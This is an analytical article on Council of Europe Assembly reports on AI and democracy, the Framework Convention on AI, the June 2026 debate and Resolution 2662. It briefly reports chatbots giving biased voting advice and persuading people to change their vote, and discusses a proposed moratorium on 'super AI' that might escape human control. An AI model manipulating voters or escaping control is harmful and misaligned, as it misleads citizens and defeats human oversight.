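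Her complaint about the companies became the main argument for regulation. In the resolution, PACE judged voluntary ethical principles insufficient because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight and accountability. A company that writes its own ethical code can also change it and decide whether it has broken it, and voters cannot remove the company's managers. PACE also thought that the large companies, once simple channels between citizens and institutions, now filtered information and set the agenda, and that they put their shareholders' profits before the common good.

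The Assembly therefore wanted a legally binding instrument based on five principles:

- transparency, including whether people can get an explanation of how a system works
- justice and fairness, including non-discrimination
- human responsibility for decisions, with liability and remedies
- safety and security
- privacy and data protection

The four AI reports adopted alongside hers shared these principles, and dozens of companies and governments had already published similar lists. The request for an oversight body was more distinctive. The Assembly wanted the body to be independent, with technical, legal and ethical expertise, and able to follow new technology and assess the risks. The Assembly also asked for more transparency about how platforms' algorithms select content, and for more user control over the results.

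The work that led to the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, began before Bergamini's report made this request. The Committee of Ministers had already set up a preparatory committee, CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework was feasible, and the Assembly welcomed this in its resolution. CAHAI finished its study in December 2020, less than two months after the resolution, so the Assembly can't have influenced much of it.

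The recommendation may have mattered slightly more. In it, the Assembly urged the ministers to support a binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention", Agence Europe reported. Governments had not yet committed to a treaty, and the recommendation gave some support to those that wanted one. But Bergamini had left the Assembly by the time negotiators began drafting in 2022.

The treaty is also weakest on the private sector, the point that had worried her most. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but lets each state choose how to deal with other companies. The Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted this imbalance, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. National bodies and a conference of the parties oversee the treaty, whereas the Assembly had wanted a single expert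 body.

The treaty was not in force when her second report reached the Assembly in June 2026. It can take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and a further wait of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău.

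Speakers in the June debate disagreed about how many parties had ratified the treaty. Larysa Bilozir of Ukraine said that five had and that the treaty was in force. Danuta Jazłowiecka of Poland said that 20 countries and the EU had signed but only the EU had ratified. She was almost certainly right, because the resolution under debate urged states to ratify so that the treaty could enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also gives a ratification date for the EU but none for signatories such as Canada, Iceland and Japan.

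As of June, the treaty still needed four ratifications, all by the end of August if it was to be in force before the end of 2026. Since the EU acted for its 27 members, the Council members still needed will probably be non-EU countries, such as Switzerland, the United Kingdom or North Macedonia.

### The second report

The political affairs committee held three hearings in 2025 for the new report (Doc. 16417):

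- In March it heard Daniel Innerarity, a philosopher who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute. He later contributed notes on geopolitics, written with colleagues.
- In June it heard Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data-analysis company; Audrey Herblin-Stoop of the French AI developer Mistral AI; and Julie Lavet and Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
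- In December it heard Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who represented non-governmental organisations on the Council's AI committee.

Four of the six witnesses worked for AI companies, but the draft resolution still included antitrust laws and liability for harm. It also proposed that states consider a moratorium on super AI, although the committee had heard no independent specialist in the safety of the most advanced systems.

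In her explanatory memorandum, Bergamini first writes that companies and political actors can use personal data to profile voters and send them messages that play on their preferences. She writes that AI also makes false articles, images and voices cheap to produce, while checking them remains slow. Platforms earn money from content that holds people's attention, so they have little reason to remove divisive fakes quickly. Bergamini adds that networks such as Portal Kombat, a Russian operation that the French authorities identified in 2024, publish so many false stories that some end up in the data companies use to train chatbots.

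Her main electoral examples are Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, and Moldova, where she says Russia spent the equivalent of over 1 per cent of the country's GDP on disinformation in 2025. Both are serious cases of interference, but she doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of money and ordinary social media campaigns. Her evidence on chatbots is more direct. She cites a study in Canada and the United States that showed how these could persuade people to change their vote, and a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that chatbots gave biased voting advice.

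She also asked ChatGPT whether it was a threat to democracy. The answer mentioned "ethical guidelines", and Bergamini asked who had defined them as ethical and who made sure that anyone followed them. She had made the same objection to self-written codes in Paris.

She argues that AI could explain complicated policies to citizens, summarise large consultations, find positions that opposing groups share, speed up public services and detect fake content. One of her examples is Diella, the "AI minister" that Albania put in charge of public procurement in 2025, hoping to make the process incorruptible. She doesn't discuss who would be accountable for a bad contract, though in 2019 she had worried about this kind of delegation.

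The biggest change from the first report is that in 2026 Bergamini wanted Europe to build AI as well as regulate it, whereas in 2020 the Assembly had mainly wanted regulation. Her reason was that countries that control data centres, computing power and energy could shut off services that others depend on. Her example was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that seemed to outperform humans at finding security flaws. Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations, which left other companies and even government bodies at a disadvantage.

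She doesn't think regulation is what holds Europe back, and she calls the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy". Clear rules can help developers by making their obligations predictable. She thinks the real obstacles may be fragmented capital markets, the lack of a single digital market, punitive bankruptcy laws and a greater aversion to risk. This is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how much each one matters. The Council of Europe can do little about any of them, because the EU and national governments control economic policy.

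### The debate and Resolution 2662

Bergamini presented the report on 24 June 2026. She opened her speech by asking her colleagues how they knew that what they were seeing was real (PACE, 2026, morning sitting, 11.20). She said that trust, power and time were at stake, and called for ratifying the treaty, holding developers to account, building European technology, and having national parliaments take AI seriously, perhaps through dedicated committees.

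In places she went further than the draft resolution. She spoke of "breaking up dangerous concentrations of power in a handful of companies", whereas the draft included only antitrust laws to prevent them. She said the most dangerous fakes needed mandatory watermarking and fact-checking, while the draft gave these as an example of what states could do.

Most speakers praised the report, but several raised objections:

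- Victoria Tiblom of Sweden, speaking for the European Conservatives, Patriots & Affiliates, warned that Europe could bury its innovators in compliance and "regulate ourselves into irrelevance".
- Roland Rino Büchel of Switzerland and Sir Edward Leigh of the United Kingdom thought the fear itself exaggerated. Büchel pointed out that people had once seen the printing press and radio as threats too.
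- José María Sánchez García of Spain saw the resolution as a way for the establishment to give governments control over content.
- Ivan Račan of Croatia supported the report but said that it had no realistic way to enforce rules on companies in the United States and China.
- Damien Cottier of Switzerland, speaking for the liberals, said that Europe must not stifle innovation and doubted that a moratorium was the best approach. His group still supported the report.

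Račan's objection is the most damaging, because it applies even if Bergamini is right about every threat. Her proposals for liability and redress depend on states being able to make foreign companies comply. The EU can do this to some extent, since companies want access to its market, but a small country outside it has much less leverage. Sánchez García also had a point, though he overstated it. In 2021 Bergamini objected to a private company deciding alone who could speak online. Mandatory fact-checking would require someone to decide what is false, and the resolution does not specify who.

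She had three minutes to reply that afternoon and answered almost none of this. According to the record of the sitting (PACE, 2026), she praised a speech on education by the Estonian minister Kristina Kallas and agreed with those who wanted a European AI industry, saying Europe would be "on the sidelines" without one.

Bergamini said that politicians should treat ChatGPT as a competitor. Several members had admitted consulting a chatbot before speaking, and Marie-Christine Dalloz of France had cited a survey in which 16 per cent of respondents had relied on one to choose a candidate. Bergamini thought that this competition might push politicians to improve public debate, so that fewer citizens would ask a chatbot how to vote.

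The Assembly accepted three amendments without objection, all of which the committee had already approved. Comparing the draft with the final text, for which Bergamini was rapporteur, shows what they added:

- **Paragraph 17.15** asks states to close any gap between their rules on AI and their rules on online platforms, now that social media and search engines include generative AI.
- **Paragraph 18.4** asks for better coordination between the states that have signed the Framework Convention.
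- **Paragraph 19.5** calls European AI technology and infrastructure essential to democratic security. It asks states to avoid depending on foreign or private providers and to ensure fair access for smaller countries, public-interest research and small firms.

The last of these closely matches an amendment on capacity that Márton Hajdu of Hungary described in the debate. The amendment strengthened the part of the report that Bergamini had stressed most in her speech. The Assembly then adopted Resolution 2662 by 91 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to PACE's *Vote on Resolution*. Fewer than a third of the Assembly's 306 representatives voted.

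### The moratorium on super AI

Paragraph 17.14 passed unchanged. It asks states to "consider" defining red lines on certain technologies and a moratorium on the development of super AI. The resolution describes super AI as AI that would surpass human abilities and might become conscious and escape human control. The 2020 resolution contained no similar provision.

The clause calls on states only to consider a moratorium. It gives no test for recognising super AI, no duration and no means of verification. Bergamini's memorandum cites two stronger appeals from 2025. The AI Red Lines Initiative sought an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, and the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Assembly adopted neither set of conditions.

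It addressed the clause to the Council's member and observer states. The United States is an observer but China is not, so the request applies to only one of the two countries where, according to the resolution, most cutting-edge development takes place. It also made no recommendation to the Committee of Ministers this time. The ministers normally reply to a recommendation, but governments can ignore a request in a resolution without explanation.

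The same resolution calls for "eliminating the barriers to innovation in Europe" and for more tolerance of controlled risk. Those aims are compatible with a ban on super AI if super AI is a small and recognisable category. A government could then fund quantum computing, medical software and public data centres while forbidding one kind of system. But developers may approach super AI by improving the same general models that Europe now wants to build for itself, and without a threshold, nobody can say when a European project should stop.

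Bergamini writes that a country with general or super AI would pose an unprecedented threat to its rivals, which gives each of them a reason to keep developing it unless all stop together. She suggests nuclear treaties as a possible model but doesn't explain how inspectors would check compliance. Europe would lose little by adopting a moratorium alone, since its developers are behind, but this would do almost nothing to prevent the danger she describes.

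Her account of existing technology also makes super AI seem more remote than it may be. In the memorandum, she describes current AI as "narrow", meaning that it performs specific, limited tasks under instructions, and "general" AI as a possible future development. This was a poor description of the leading systems of June 2026, when a single model could write software, translate, summarise legislation and argue about politics. Her own examples don't fit the description either. She quotes ChatGPT on democracy, wants AI to mediate public deliberations, and cites Stanford University's finding that AI was outpacing the tests designed to measure it.

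"Narrow" is defensible only in an older, looser sense, covering any system that does not match humans in every area. Even then, it obscures how much one system could do. The word appears in her memorandum but not in the resolution.

It is unclear how much the moratorium matters to Bergamini. The memorandum reports other people's calls for limits but does not itself argue for a moratorium, and its conclusions do not mention one. She did not mention it in her opening speech or respond to Cottier's doubts in her reply. The official news item, Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026), omits it too. She put the clause before the Assembly as rapporteur, but in public she argued instead for the treaty, for accountability and for a European AI industry.
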